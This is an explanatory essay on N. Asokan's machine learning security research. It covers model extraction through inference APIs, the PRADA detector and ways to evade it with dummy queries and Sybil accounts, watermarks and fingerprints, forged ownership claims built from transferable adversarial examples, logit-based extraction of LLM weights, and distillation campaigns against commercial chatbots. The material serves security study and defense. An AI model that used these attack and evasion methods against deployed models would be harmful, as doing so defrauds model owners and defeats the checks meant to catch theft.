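# N. Asokan on machine learning security: realistic adversaries, model ownership and defenses that work together

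## Who N. Asokan is and how he frames the problem

N. Asokan, a computer scientist who works on systems security, is a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada and heads the Secure Systems Group. Since the late 2010s, much of his research has been on how attackers fool machine learning models, copy them or extract private data from them, and what the people who run the models can do about it. The group's papers and his own talks repeatedly make the same argument. A trained model is valuable property, so people will try to take it. A defense means little unless its designer has described the attacker realistically. Anyone who deploys a model faces several kinds of attacker, so each defense also has to work alongside the others.

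Asokan came to the subject from industry. After a doctorate at Waterloo, he worked in corporate laboratories from 1995 to 2012, spending three years at IBM in Zurich and fourteen at Nokia, where he built up the security research team. He was then a professor at the University of Helsinki and Aalto University before returning to Waterloo in 2019. He was also executive director of Waterloo's Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute from 2021 to 2025, according to his 2026 biography, though some older pages still call him director. In January 2026 he took a part-time visiting chair at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm to strengthen its systems security research (KTH, 2026).

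In April 2026, Asokan presented *A Brief Introduction to Secure Systems Group @KTH* at a workshop to introduce the group to KTH. He drew a triangle with security, usability and cost of deployment at its corners, and asked how to build systems that are easy to use and cheap to deploy but still secure enough. Besides machine learning, the group works on hardware that protects software, which is relevant to his argument that hardware cannot keep a model safe.

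Asokan says security researchers bring to machine learning the habit of asking what an opponent would do. He explained this in September 2022 on Intel's podcast Cyber Security Inside (2022), where he appeared with two other professors, Farinaz Koushanfar and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi. His example, in the transcript from InTechnology Podcast's *What That Means with Camille*, was face recognition. An AI expert would collect ten pictures of each guest and check that the system never mistakes one guest for another. But if Sadeghi wanted to pass for Asokan, he would try glasses or makeup until the system got it wrong. The expert's test measures accuracy only on honest inputs, which attackers don't send. Asokan acknowledged in the same conversation that some errors of this kind are fundamental, because any model only approximates reality. He suggested catching or compensating for them in the system as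 a whole. He was optimistic about the long run and compared AI with air travel, which must have been frightening once.

### The pipeline and its adversaries

Asokan draws machine learning as a pipeline. Data owners supply records, which a trainer turns into a model, relying on software libraries written by others. An inference service provider runs the model, and clients send it inputs and get outputs back. On the drawing he writes, "Where is the adversary? What is its target?" In *Confidence in AI*, he then works through these questions systematically, placing an attacker at one position in the pipeline after another.

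| Where the adversary is | What the adversary does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| At the input | Alters something the model looks at, such as a road sign, so that the model misreads it | Integrity of the model |
| Among the data owners | Slips bad records into the training data ("poisoning") | Integrity of the model |
| In the trainer's software | Makes the model store training data, then draws it out with a crafted query | Privacy of the training data |
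| At the client, studying answers | Works out from the answers what the training data contained, or whose records were in it | Privacy of the training data |
| At the client, collecting answers | Uses the answers to build a copy of the model | Confidentiality of the model |
| At the inference service | Records what clients ask and builds profiles of them | Privacy of the clients |

The client appears twice as an adversary, with different aims, and a defense against one may not stop the other. The inference service is also a potential adversary. A client may try to steal its model, but a client who asks it whether an app is malicious also reveals which app they use. So in the drawing, no party is always the victim. Asokan's group later applied the same suspicion to ownership disputes, where earlier work had mostly assumed that the accuser was honest.

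A full answer to his two questions, called an *adversary model* or threat model, specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do.

### A model for sale

A hypothetical example will help define the other terms. Suppose a company gathers photographs of birds, pays ornithologists to label the species, and trains a model to identify them. It charges customers a cent per picture. A customer uploads a photograph through an interface called the *inference API* and receives a species and a probability, without ever seeing the model.

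One customer uploads fifty thousand of his own photographs, saves the answers, and trains a new model on the pairs. This is *model extraction*, and the copy is a *surrogate model*. The adversary model describes a paying customer who wants a rival service, knows that the company's model names birds but not how it works inside, and can send as many pictures as he can afford.

When the rival service opens, the company may want to prove that the service's model came from its own. In *model ownership resolution*, or MOR, an accuser shows a judge evidence that a suspect's model derives from the accuser's. The evidence can be a *watermark*, behavior that the company deliberately put into its model or the model's answers to help it recognize copies. For example, it might have trained the model to call a few odd abstract pictures "penguin". The evidence can also be a *fingerprint*, an identifying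 trait that the company finds in its finished model without changing it. The judge may test the suspect's model on a *trigger set*, which is a set of inputs paired with the outputs expected from a copy.

Either party may cheat. A *malicious suspect* holds a stolen model and tries to evade the test, for instance by retraining it a little until the penguins disappear. A *malicious accuser* tries to have an independently trained model judged stolen. The natural tool for this is *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Some are *transferable*, meaning they also fool models they were not made for. If the accuser fills the trigger set with pictures that most bird models misread in the same way, an innocent competitor fails the test.

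Besides guarding against theft, the company may use *adversarial training*, which means training the model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. If some photographs came from private gardens, it may also want *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect the model, which trainers usually enforce by adding noise. But noise that limits the effect of single records may also destroy a watermark that depends on a few odd records. Asokan's group says there is a *conflict* between two defenses when using them together reduces the model's accuracy, or the effectiveness of either defense, too much.

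### Models as property

In *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan calls models a business advantage and intellectual property, and he argues from their cost. The owner has paid to gather, curate and label relevant data, to find people who can choose the right training method, and to run the training. A thief avoids these costs. Nearly the same list, without the word "curating", appeared in the 2019 slides for *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (deep neural networks), which Asokan wrote with Atli, Szyller and colleagues.

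This is a convincing argument about motive, but the slides assert without discussion that a model is legally property. Stealing also has costs. The customer in the bird example still had to find photographs, pay for the answers and train a model, so stealing makes sense only when the total cost is well below the owner's.

Asokan defines "steal" as to "derive model from someone else's model without their consent to do so". This covers both copying the model file and rebuilding the model from its answers. Whether a derived model is stolen therefore depends on consent, which can't be determined from the model itself. Two surrogate models could be identical even if one was made under a license and the other without the owner's permission. A watermark or a fingerprint can at best show that one model descends from another, so a judge also needs a contract to establish whether the owner consented.

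Asokan seems to have become more careful with the word "steal". In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Asokan, April 2023), he gave the definition but still wrote of an adversary who steals the model, with no quotation marks around the verb. By July he was using them. In *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy* (November 2024), he added that "model derivation may even become a desirable business model", and by May 2025 he was linking that line to OpenAI's page on distillation through its API. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which is technically what the bird customer did. Beside that link he put a news story about OpenAI and DeepSeek, the Chinese company that OpenAI accused of copying ChatGPT in this way.

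Why can an owner not simply lock the model up? Asokan (2023), in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, answers by separating two kinds of access. With *white-box* access a user physically has the model, knows its structure and can watch it run, as with software on the user's own phone. Against theft of that sort he lists three protections:

- keeping the model on a cloud service behind a firewall;
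- running it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that the processor shields from the rest of the machine;
- computing with the model in encrypted form.

All of them leave the user with *black-box* access, which means sending inputs through an interface and reading what comes back.

A model's answers are the product, so its owner cannot block them with a firewall or keep them encrypted from the customer. Each answer is also a label of the kind the owner paid experts to produce, and the owner now sells these labels one at a time through the API. Asokan therefore says that "inference APIs are oracles that leak information", where an oracle is anything that answers questions on demand. He concludes that cryptography and hardware security are insufficient for protecting a model, though he still recommends them against outright copying. In 2018, his group began testing how good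 a copy an attacker can build from answers alone.

He also writes that current solutions for detecting or blocking extraction while it happens "are not effective". The remaining option is to deter thieves by making ownership provable afterwards, which is the purpose of MOR.

### From "Boogeyman" to "Meta concerns"

Published interviews with Asokan are scarce, so his slides and abstracts are the main record of what he thinks. Two headlines name him in *CPI Media*, the list of press coverage kept by his old institute at the University of Waterloo, and both are about paper awards he shared with co-authors. The slides give his positions but little of the reasoning he would have spoken aloud, and most credit joint work with students and colleagues. They do show how his questions changed.

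The earliest talk in the series took its title from a paper that Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) posted that October, with Asokan as last author, on whether the extraction of complex models was a "Real Threat or Boogeyman?" In the slides they prepared in December, Atli and colleagues said that a model's confidentiality matters, that clients can extract models through an API, and that owners can use watermarking as a deterrent. One takeaway, "adversaries are multi-lateral; defenses need to be, too", pointed toward Asokan's later subject.

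Asokan was still giving the talk under that title in June 2022. Asokan (2022) introduced it by defining trustworthy AI as AI that meets security, privacy, ethical and legal criteria even when someone behaves adversarially. The April 2023 deck has two title slides, the old one and "Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses: Where are we now?", and its outline adds a question about deploying several protections at once. He used the old title once more, for a seminar on 8 May at KAUST, a Saudi university (*Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, 2023). In July he gave the new version as a keynote at ASIACCS, a computer security conference. The published abstract, *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* (2023), listed the robustness of MOR schemes as a topic, and the July slides made it a separate question. The new title suited the evidence better, because the old one asked whether extraction was a boogeyman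 and he had already answered "yes" to whether it is a threat. His favored remedy had also changed, from watermarking to fingerprinting, which he called promising. He rated both robustness against false accusations and combining defenses as "needs work". He repeated the talk at KTH in January 2024.

By November 2024, Asokan was using model theft as the worked example in a broader talk, *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, about how researchers in the field work. He asked whether they use the right adversary models and whether practitioners can deploy defenses against several risks together. In the May 2025 version of the talk, he again answered "needs work" to both questions and called for "widely accepted, streamlined adversary models". That October, a Waterloo webinar covered the same concerns for a professional audience. Its program, in WatSPEED's *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), included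 model theft, jailbreaking (getting a model to produce outputs it should refuse) and failures caused by uncoordinated defenses.

At a KTH workshop in April 2026, Asokan was still asking whether security proposals for AI make the right assumptions about adversaries. He also presented work on a chatbot whose owner sells features separately and locks the ones a customer has not paid for. Buse Gul Atli, first author of the 2019 paper and by then an assistant professor at Linköping University, also spoke there. According to KTH, she discussed academic threat models that let attackers send unlimited queries, an assumption that often fails in real mobile networks.

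Fairness, explainability and alignment (whether an AI system pursues what people want of it) are peripheral to how Asokan frames the problem. The 2023 decks list fairness and explainability among the challenges of trustworthy AI, and later decks add alignment and put all three in square brackets as "other concerns". In *Confidence in AI*, Asokan gives unaligned AI half a slide, with links to a web comic and Wikipedia's article on alignment. He gives fairness somewhat more attention, mostly as another property that a defense might disturb.

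## 2018 to 2020: is stealing a model through its API a realistic threat?

Other researchers had already copied simple models through inference APIs when Asokan's group, then at Aalto University, took up the problem in 2018. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built a stronger attack on neural networks and a detector for such attacks.

Their attacker starts with only about ten real pictures of each class the model recognizes, sends them to the API and trains a first surrogate model on the predictions it returns. The attacker then makes more pictures by altering the pixels of existing ones to move the surrogate's prediction toward a different class, sends these to the API and retrains the surrogate on the new predictions. After about 100,000 queries to a model that recognizes handwritten digits, the surrogate agreed with the original on 97.9% of test digits, compared with 95.1%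 for an earlier attack. On a model for German traffic signs, the new method improved agreement by 46 percentage points.

### How PRADA catches synthetic queries

PRADA compares each picture a client sends with that client's earlier ones and records the distance to the nearest picture that the model put in the same class. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest client's pictures to do the same. An attacker who makes pictures by changing pixel values by a fixed step produces many distances of almost the same size, which show up as spikes in the distribution.

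Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards the outliers and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how closely a sample fits a normal distribution:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ are the distances in order of size, $\bar{x}$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the values expected in a normal sample. A $W$ near 1 means the distances fit a normal distribution well. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ drops below a threshold that the model's owner chooses.

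On the digit model, with a threshold of 0.96, PRADA detected the earlier synthetic-picture attack after 120 queries and the group's own attack after 130, with no false alarms. On the traffic-sign model, a threshold of 0.87 avoided false alarms, but PRADA never detected one of the group's own attacks because its large steps happened to produce natural-looking distances. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, but also caused many false alarms for a client that behaved like a self-driving car, sending repeated pictures of the same sign as it approached. The abstract's claim of perfect detection without false positives therefore holds only for attacks that others had already published.

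Juuti and colleagues also worked out how to evade their own detector. An attacker who knows the method can add dummy queries that restore the bell curve, which is estimated to require at least three to ten times as many extra queries. The attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts (a *Sybil attack*), because PRADA analyzes each client separately.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that attackers have few real pictures. An attacker with plenty of them doesn't need to generate more, so there is no fixed step to detect. In slides from about 2021, Asokan concedes that PRADA is ineffective unless the queries use synthetic data. *D-ADD* (2025), a defense by other researchers, supports this with tests that sent ordinary pictures of clothing to a digit-recognition model, as an attacker with plenty of data might. PRADA could not tell these queries from legitimate ones.

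### Knockoff nets on five models

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published an attack of this kind, Knockoff nets, in 2019. In the "Boogeyman" paper, Atli and colleagues asked whether the attack would work outside the conditions its inventors had chosen.

Some of those conditions make the attack harder, because the attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture, its training data, its purpose or what its output classes mean. Others make it easier, because the attacker can collect unlimited real images, send unlimited queries, see the full list of probabilities for each query, and start from a public model already trained on a large image collection. Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 categories, to each of five victim models and trained a surrogate on each victim's outputs. The victims and surrogates all started from the same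 pre-trained network, ResNet34.

| Victim model | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Ratio | Attack queries caught | Honest queries passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 256 classes | 74.6% | 72.2% | 0.97 | 63% | 56% |
| Bird species, 200 classes | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.91 | 93% | 93% |
| Eye disease, 5 classes | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0.75 | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97 | 99% | 99% |
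| Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93 | 96% | 96% |

All the copies except the eye-disease one are good enough to compete with the original. Some of those four still have weak spots that don't show in their average accuracy. The animals-and-vehicles copy recognized only 79% of horses, compared with 96% for the original, because the original had labeled few of the ImageNet pictures "horse". Still, the attack was cheap. According to Asokan's slides, training a copy takes about three days on one graphics processor and costs $120 to $170. The queries would add $1,000 at the imaginary bird company's price of one cent per picture.

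The last two columns describe a detector that the group built for this attack. It is a second classifier, placed in front of the API, that separates pictures resembling the victim's training data from those that don't. Atli and colleagues trained it with other ImageNet pictures in place of the attacker's, and it did almost as well when the attacker switched to a different public collection. Because it checks each query separately, splitting the queries among accounts doesn't help the attacker avoid detection. But it failed on everyday objects, where 42% of the victim's categories also appear in ImageNet, and even the bird company would have to reject 7% of pictures from honest users.

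### What changes with a more realistic attacker

Atli and colleagues then replaced the original assumptions with ones they considered more realistic, and some of the changes hurt the attacker. When the API returned only the top answer without probabilities, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 41.9% for the everyday-objects surrogate and from 54.8% to 18.0% for the birds, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% for the traffic signs. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a label alone leaves out more information when there are 200 classes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ten-class surrogate also dropped, from 71.1% to 53.6%. The starting figures in this experiment are mostly lower than in the reproduction, and Asokan's slides report smaller losses, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

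A surrogate could work well without sharing the victim's architecture. One built on VGG16, a different pre-trained network, still reached 90.1% accuracy on traffic signs. The attack was weaker against a model that its owner had designed and trained from scratch. Against a small five-layer sign model with 91.5% accuracy, the surrogate reached only 54.5%, and one built on VGG16 did hardly better. Starting from a public network saves an owner money, but an attacker can start from one too. The choice of query images also mattered. When the attacker queried the other four victims with eye scans, no surrogate exceeded 41.9%.

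Somebody who wants to copy a bird model can presumably guess that it identifies birds, and can find bird pictures through a search engine or buy them. Such queries come from roughly the same distribution as the victim's training data and look like an honest customer's, so Atli and colleagues expected the detector to do no better than chance. They ran no experiment with such an attacker, though the detector's failure on everyday objects is consistent with their argument. The argument is convincing for any detector that looks only at the content of queries.

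The argument is less convincing for detectors that analyze accounts. Atli and colleagues wrote that widely distributed Sybil attacks were unlikely to be detected, and that the alternatives (charging upfront for 100,000 queries, verifying customers, limiting their rate) would inconvenience honest users and only slow a thief down. They concluded that a strong but realistic attacker can extract complex models without being noticed. Since owners could not reliably prevent or detect theft, they recommended more work on deterring it with watermarks and fingerprints, which would expose a stolen model once someone used it at large scale. Asokan has repeated the conclusion ever since, and in slides from May 2025 still described detecting a powerful but realistic adversary as "difficult/impossible".

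The paper became part of Atli Tekgül (2022), *Securing Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on realistic adversary models that Asokan supervised. Atli Tekgül applied the same standard to adversarial examples. In work led by Juuti, the group matched the best existing attacks on image classifiers with about a thousandth of the queries. Defenders who had dismissed such attacks because they needed too many queries would have to reconsider.

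### Language models

Asokan warns in his slides that methods for extracting image classifiers don't always work on language models. He also cites two early successes by other researchers. Krishna and colleagues copied models based on Google's BERT by querying them with random sequences of words, and Wallace and colleagues copied commercial translation systems.

With larger models, an attacker can try to copy the behavior or the parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) targeted the parameters in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model's last step multiplies $h$ internal numbers by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each of the $l$ tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. Since $l$ is much larger than $h$, every list of scores is a combination of the same $h$ columns of $W$. An attacker who collects more than $h$ such lists in a table can therefore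 find $h$ by computing the table's rank, and can recover $W$, up to a linear transformation, by factoring the table. Commercial APIs did not return complete lists, but some returned the top few probabilities and let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the complete lists.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final matrix of each of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. That matrix is too small a part of a model to run a rival service on. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. As with the image classifiers, how much leaked depended on how detailed each answer was, but here the owners could reduce the detail without ruining the product.

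Copying behavior is harder to stop. OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The news story on Asokan's slides also noted that OpenAI itself faced copyright claims. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling its models. A memo quoted in The News describes accounts linked to DeepSeek employees that accessed OpenAI's models through third-party routers to hide their source. This is evidence of access, but it doesn't establish how much of R1 came from OpenAI's models. In September, a joint advisory by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), said that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024. However, the advisory's list of models used to train R1 and V3 calls for caution because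 it includes GPT-5, which came out months after R1.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had noticed synchronized traffic, shared payment methods and tens of thousands of variations on the same prompts, and it traced the accounts through network addresses and request metadata. The same month, Google Cloud described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Google said its systems recognized the attack in real time.

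These reports contradict the "impossible" claim, at least for campaigns of this kind. They also count against the Boogeyman paper's prediction about Sybil attacks, since Anthropic found coordinated networks of thousands of accounts. It found them using evidence that neither PRADA nor the group's later classifier considered. The argument about content is more consistent with the reports, because Anthropic itself says a typical distillation prompt can look harmless on its own.

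"Difficult" is still the right word. Anthropic spotted MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, but MiniMax still had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, which is a lot of training data. New accounts replaced banned ones, and one network mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. By September, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, according to a news summary by ClawBeat (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the first activity OpenAI observed to early July. Companies can count only the extraction they recognize. A patient attacker who needs 100,000 answers on one narrow subject would send less than 1% of MiniMax's traffic, and the reports can't rule out that some have done so unnoticed.

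The most direct challenge to Asokan is to the claim in his 2025 slides that current solutions for blocking model theft are "not effective". In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, linked the drop to limits on access to Claude's reasoning. This approach resembles the label-only API in the Boogeyman experiments. Radar Digital (2026) reported a false positive rate below 0.1%, far lower than that of the group's detector in 2019, but added that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that Anthropic blocks.

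If the figure is correct, blocking works much better than Asokan allowed. But a copy made with less data is not necessarily proportionally worse. The traffic-sign surrogate kept nearly all its accuracy without the probabilities. When the newsletter Interconnects discussed Anthropic's February accusations, its central question was how much the Chinese laboratories gain from distillation. Anthropic's post counts exchanges and accounts but gives no measurement like the ratios Atli and colleagues calculated for their surrogates.

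Some owners may not want to block distillation. OpenAI offers it as a service, which Asokan cites as an example of how model derivation may become a desirable business. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method when a laboratory uses it on its own models. If a company sells permission to distill, its paying customers will send the same repetitive, high-volume queries as thieves. To enforce the license, the company has to know which customers have permission and be able to show where an unlicensed model came from.

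## 2019 to 2025: proving ownership, and the problem of false accusers

Asokan's group had started working on a deterrent before the Boogeyman paper recommended one. The standard method at the time was a watermark that Adi and colleagues published in 2018. The owner picks pictures that have nothing to do with the model's task, gives each a random wrong label, and trains the model on them along with the ordinary data. A large neural network has enough spare capacity to memorize these labels with little loss of accuracy. A copy of the model file repeats the planted labels, which an unrelated model would match only by chance. The bird company's "penguins" are this kind of watermark.

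Asokan writes in his slides that the watermark "cannot resist model extraction". The customer who uploads fifty thousand bird photographs never sends an abstract picture, so the answers he trains on include no penguins.

### DAWN: planting the watermark in the answers

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) moved the watermark from the model to the API, which returns wrong answers to a small fraction of queries. A customer who trains a surrogate model on these answers embeds the watermark in it.

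A keyed hash chooses the queries. This is a function that turns an input and a secret key into 256 bits that look random to anyone without the key. DAWN reads the first 128 bits as a number and gives a wrong answer if

$$\text{HMAC}(K_w, x)[0,127] < r_w \times 2^{128}$$

where $K_w$ is the key, $x$ the input and $r_w$ the fraction of queries to watermark. The other 128 bits determine how DAWN shuffles the probabilities of the likeliest classes. The same picture always gets the same answer, whichever account sends it, so asking twice doesn't expose the trick.

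At a rate of 0.5%, the bird customer would receive about 250 wrong labels. The pictures given those labels become the trigger set, and since he chose them, they also identify his account. Szyller and colleagues found that DAWN watermarked every surrogate produced by two leading extraction attacks, with a confidence above $1-2^{-64}$. The wrong labels reduce accuracy by 0.03 to 0.5%, for honest customers too, because DAWN can't distinguish them from thieves. That loss may be tolerable when identifying birds, but less so when identifying eye disease.

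DAWN assumes that the thief accepts every answer as true and later offers the surrogate through an API that a judge can query. Asokan also writes in his slides that "finding suitable mapping functions is difficult". Changing one pixel changes the whole hash, so a thief could send two nearly identical copies of each picture and discard both when the answers differ. DAWN therefore needs a function that maps near-identical pictures to the same value before hashing. Asokan adds that watermarks in general tend not to be robust and that they make a model less useful.

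### Fingerprints and innocent lookalikes

A fingerprint does not change the model or its answers. A scheme by Lukas and colleagues uses *conferrable* adversarial examples, which fool copies of the owner's model but not independent models. The owner has to train many models of both kinds to find these examples, and Asokan objects to the amount of computation this takes.

Dataset inference, published by Maini and colleagues in 2021, takes less computation. It works because a model and its copies tend to place the original training records further from their decision boundaries, where their answers change. To estimate this distance for a record, the owner adds noise step by step until the suspect's model changes its answer, and repeats this in several random directions. Measuring 100 records can take 30,000 queries. The owner then uses a statistical test to compare the results for private and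 public records. If they differ, the test classifies the suspect's model as stolen.

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, showed that innocent models can fail this test if their training data merely resembles the owner's. For a simplified linear model, they derived the probability of a false positive:

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

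Here $m$ is the number of training records, $k$ the number of private records that the owner reveals, $D$ the number of pure-noise features in each record, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With $m = 50{,}000$ and $D = 10$, revealing 10,000 private records still leaves a 31% chance of accusing an innocent party. With ten records, which Maini and colleagues had considered enough, the chance is about 49%. Raising $D$ would reduce the chance of a false accusation, but at $D = 1{,}000$ the model's accuracy is at most 62%. Szyller and colleagues also proved that false positives occur in more realistic, non-linear models, and confirmed it by experiment.

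Thieves can also evade dataset inference. Adversarial training on the stolen data hid the theft, although it lowered the model's accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points. In his slides, Asokan calls dataset inference susceptible to both false accusations and missed thefts "under certain conditions". That understates the problem, because false accusations can arise when two companies train on similar data, as competitors usually do.

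The group also built fingerprints for other kinds of model, including graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, such as who knows whom. These networks represent each item as a list of numbers called an embedding. GrOVe, by Waheed, Duddu and Asokan (listed in the Secure Systems Group's *Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*), uses the embeddings as the fingerprint. Asokan says it works against high-fidelity extraction, where the copy closely imitates the original's behavior, but probably not against low-fidelity extraction. A low-fidelity copy can be enough for a thief who only wants to offer a rival service.

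### The dispute before a judge

The designers of these schemes mostly worried about a malicious suspect. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues, including Asokan and Szyller, asked what a malicious accuser could do. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024.

Liu and colleagues first described a procedure that covers the 16 schemes they surveyed. The accuser prepares a claim consisting of the trigger set, any auxiliary data and a *cryptographic commitment*, a published value that fixes the contents of the claim so that the accuser can't alter them later. The commitment carries a secure timestamp. In *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, his conference talk on the paper, Szyller explained that the accuser trains a model, generates the trigger set and timestamps both before the suspect's model comes online and a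 dispute begins.

The judge checks the commitment and its date, then runs the trigger set on both models. The score of a model $F$ is its *MOR accuracy*:

$$\text{MORacc}_F = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{x}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathbf{x}|} \mathbb{I}\big(v(F(x_i), y_i)\big)$$

The trigger set pairs inputs $x_i$ with expected outputs $y_i$. The function $v$ decides whether an answer counts as evidence, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. In most of the schemes, an answer counts if it matches the expected label and that label is wrong. The score is therefore the share of expected mistakes that the model makes, and the suspect loses if it exceeds a threshold $T$. The judge can set $T$ in three ways:

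- **Independent:** train several unrelated models and take their highest score. Few thieves escape, but innocent models may exceed the threshold.
- **Extracted:** make several copies of a source model and take their lowest score. This is usually the hardest threshold for a false accuser, but a thief can more easily get below it.
- **Mixed:** take the average of the two, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible choice in practice.

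### Framing a model that doesn't exist yet

A timestamp prevents an accuser from inventing evidence after examining a rival's model. A false accuser must therefore prepare the claim before the suspect's model exists, without knowing anything about its structure or parameters.

Transferable adversarial examples make this possible. Models trained for the same task on similar data learn similar decision boundaries, so a small change that pushes a picture across one model's boundary often pushes it across another's. The accuser trains several independent models and looks for altered pictures that fool all of them, since these will probably fool other models too. The judge then sees a valid commitment, an early timestamp and two models that make the same strange errors. Against dataset inference, the accuser instead alters his supposedly private records so that they lie unusually far from every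 model's boundaries.

Liu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes. The accuser's and the suspect's models had different structures and no training pictures in common. The false claim scored 94.3% against Adi's scheme, meaning the innocent model made about 94 of the 100 expected mistakes. That was above both the mixed threshold of 29.0% and the extracted threshold of 48.0%. They then made a false claim against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, using a model trained on a public collection of celebrity faces. It scored 68.4%, above the thresholds of 42.4% and 59.0%.

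The table lists these results alongside those for four other schemes. Li (b) is a watermark whose trigger pictures look almost the same as ordinary ones, which is meant to prevent forgery.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10: mixed / extracted threshold | CIFAR-10: false claim | Rekognition: mixed / extracted threshold | Rekognition: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi, planted labels | 29.0 / 48.0 | 94.3 | 42.4 / 59.0 | 68.4 |
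| Li (b), disguised triggers | 61.5 / 100.0 | 94.3 | 55.5 / 56.0 | 68.4 |
| DAWN | 38.5 / 76.0 | 69.3 | 26.0 / 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Lukas, conferrable examples | 57.5 / 87.0 | 94.3 | 28.5 / 36.0 | 68.4 |
| Dataset inference (effect size) | 81.4 / 72.8 | 100.0 | 14.1 / 8.2 | 99.9 |

Every false claim exceeds the mixed threshold. Liu and colleagues name Li (b) as the only scheme to withstand the attack at the strictest threshold, but on CIFAR-10 that threshold is 100%, which no score can exceed, so the scheme would also fail to catch a real thief. On Rekognition the threshold is lower and the false claim succeeds. DAWN's 69.3% on CIFAR-10 also falls short of its extracted threshold of 76.0%, although Liu and colleagues don't mention this in the text.

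On CIFAR-10, an accuser can produce the ten helper models and the altered pictures in a little over three hours on one graphics processor. The accuser's own model can also be less accurate than the suspect's. One with 75.0% accuracy beat the mixed thresholds against a suspect model with 86.3%.

The accuser does need data from the same distribution as the suspect's training data. Liu and colleagues say this may protect valuable models trained on rare or private records. The Rekognition result suggests that it protects ordinary models much less, because public photographs sufficed even though Liu and colleagues didn't know what Amazon had trained on. However, that test had only two possible labels, which made the accuser's task easier because any mistake by the model produced the expected label. In another respect the experiments were too hard on the accuser, who can query the suspect's model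 first and tailor the evidence to it if the model has no timestamp. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that had one.

### What a judge could do about it

The judge could generate the trigger set. With a watermark, the judge would then have to take part every time an owner trains a model, even if no dispute follows, and Asokan calls the judge a "bottleneck" in his slides. With most fingerprints, the judge can wait until there is a dispute. The remedy doesn't work for DAWN, whose trigger pictures come from customers, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.

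Alternatively, the judge could check the accuser's trigger set. A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the procedure can't cover the choice of watermark pictures, and for a fingerprint it would have to cover the whole training run, which would take an overwhelming amount of computation. More simply, the judge could train a few independent models and reject any trigger set that wrongly identifies them as copies. This is the best of the proposals because it directly tests whether the evidence can distinguish a copy from an independent model, and Szyller described it in a talk as effective for all schemes. The judge needs suitable data and must charge enough per dispute to stop an accuser from studying the test models through repeated claims. The check also depends on timestamps, since a trigger set tailored to one suspect model would pass.

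The suspect can defend against a false claim with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The reduced score is still above the mixed threshold for Adi's scheme, so the false claim would still succeed. Adversarial training also takes the innocent suspect 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. It might also conflict with the suspect's other defenses by damaging their own watermark.

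### Replies, and the move to language models

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, extended the attack to fingerprints that compare two models' outputs. They altered pictures to be so easy that every model classifies them correctly and with high confidence, which makes independent models look related. The effect was clear for one of the three methods they tested, ModelDiff, where independent models looked closer to the source than real copies did on average. For a second method, Zest, independent models still looked more distant from the source than the copies did.

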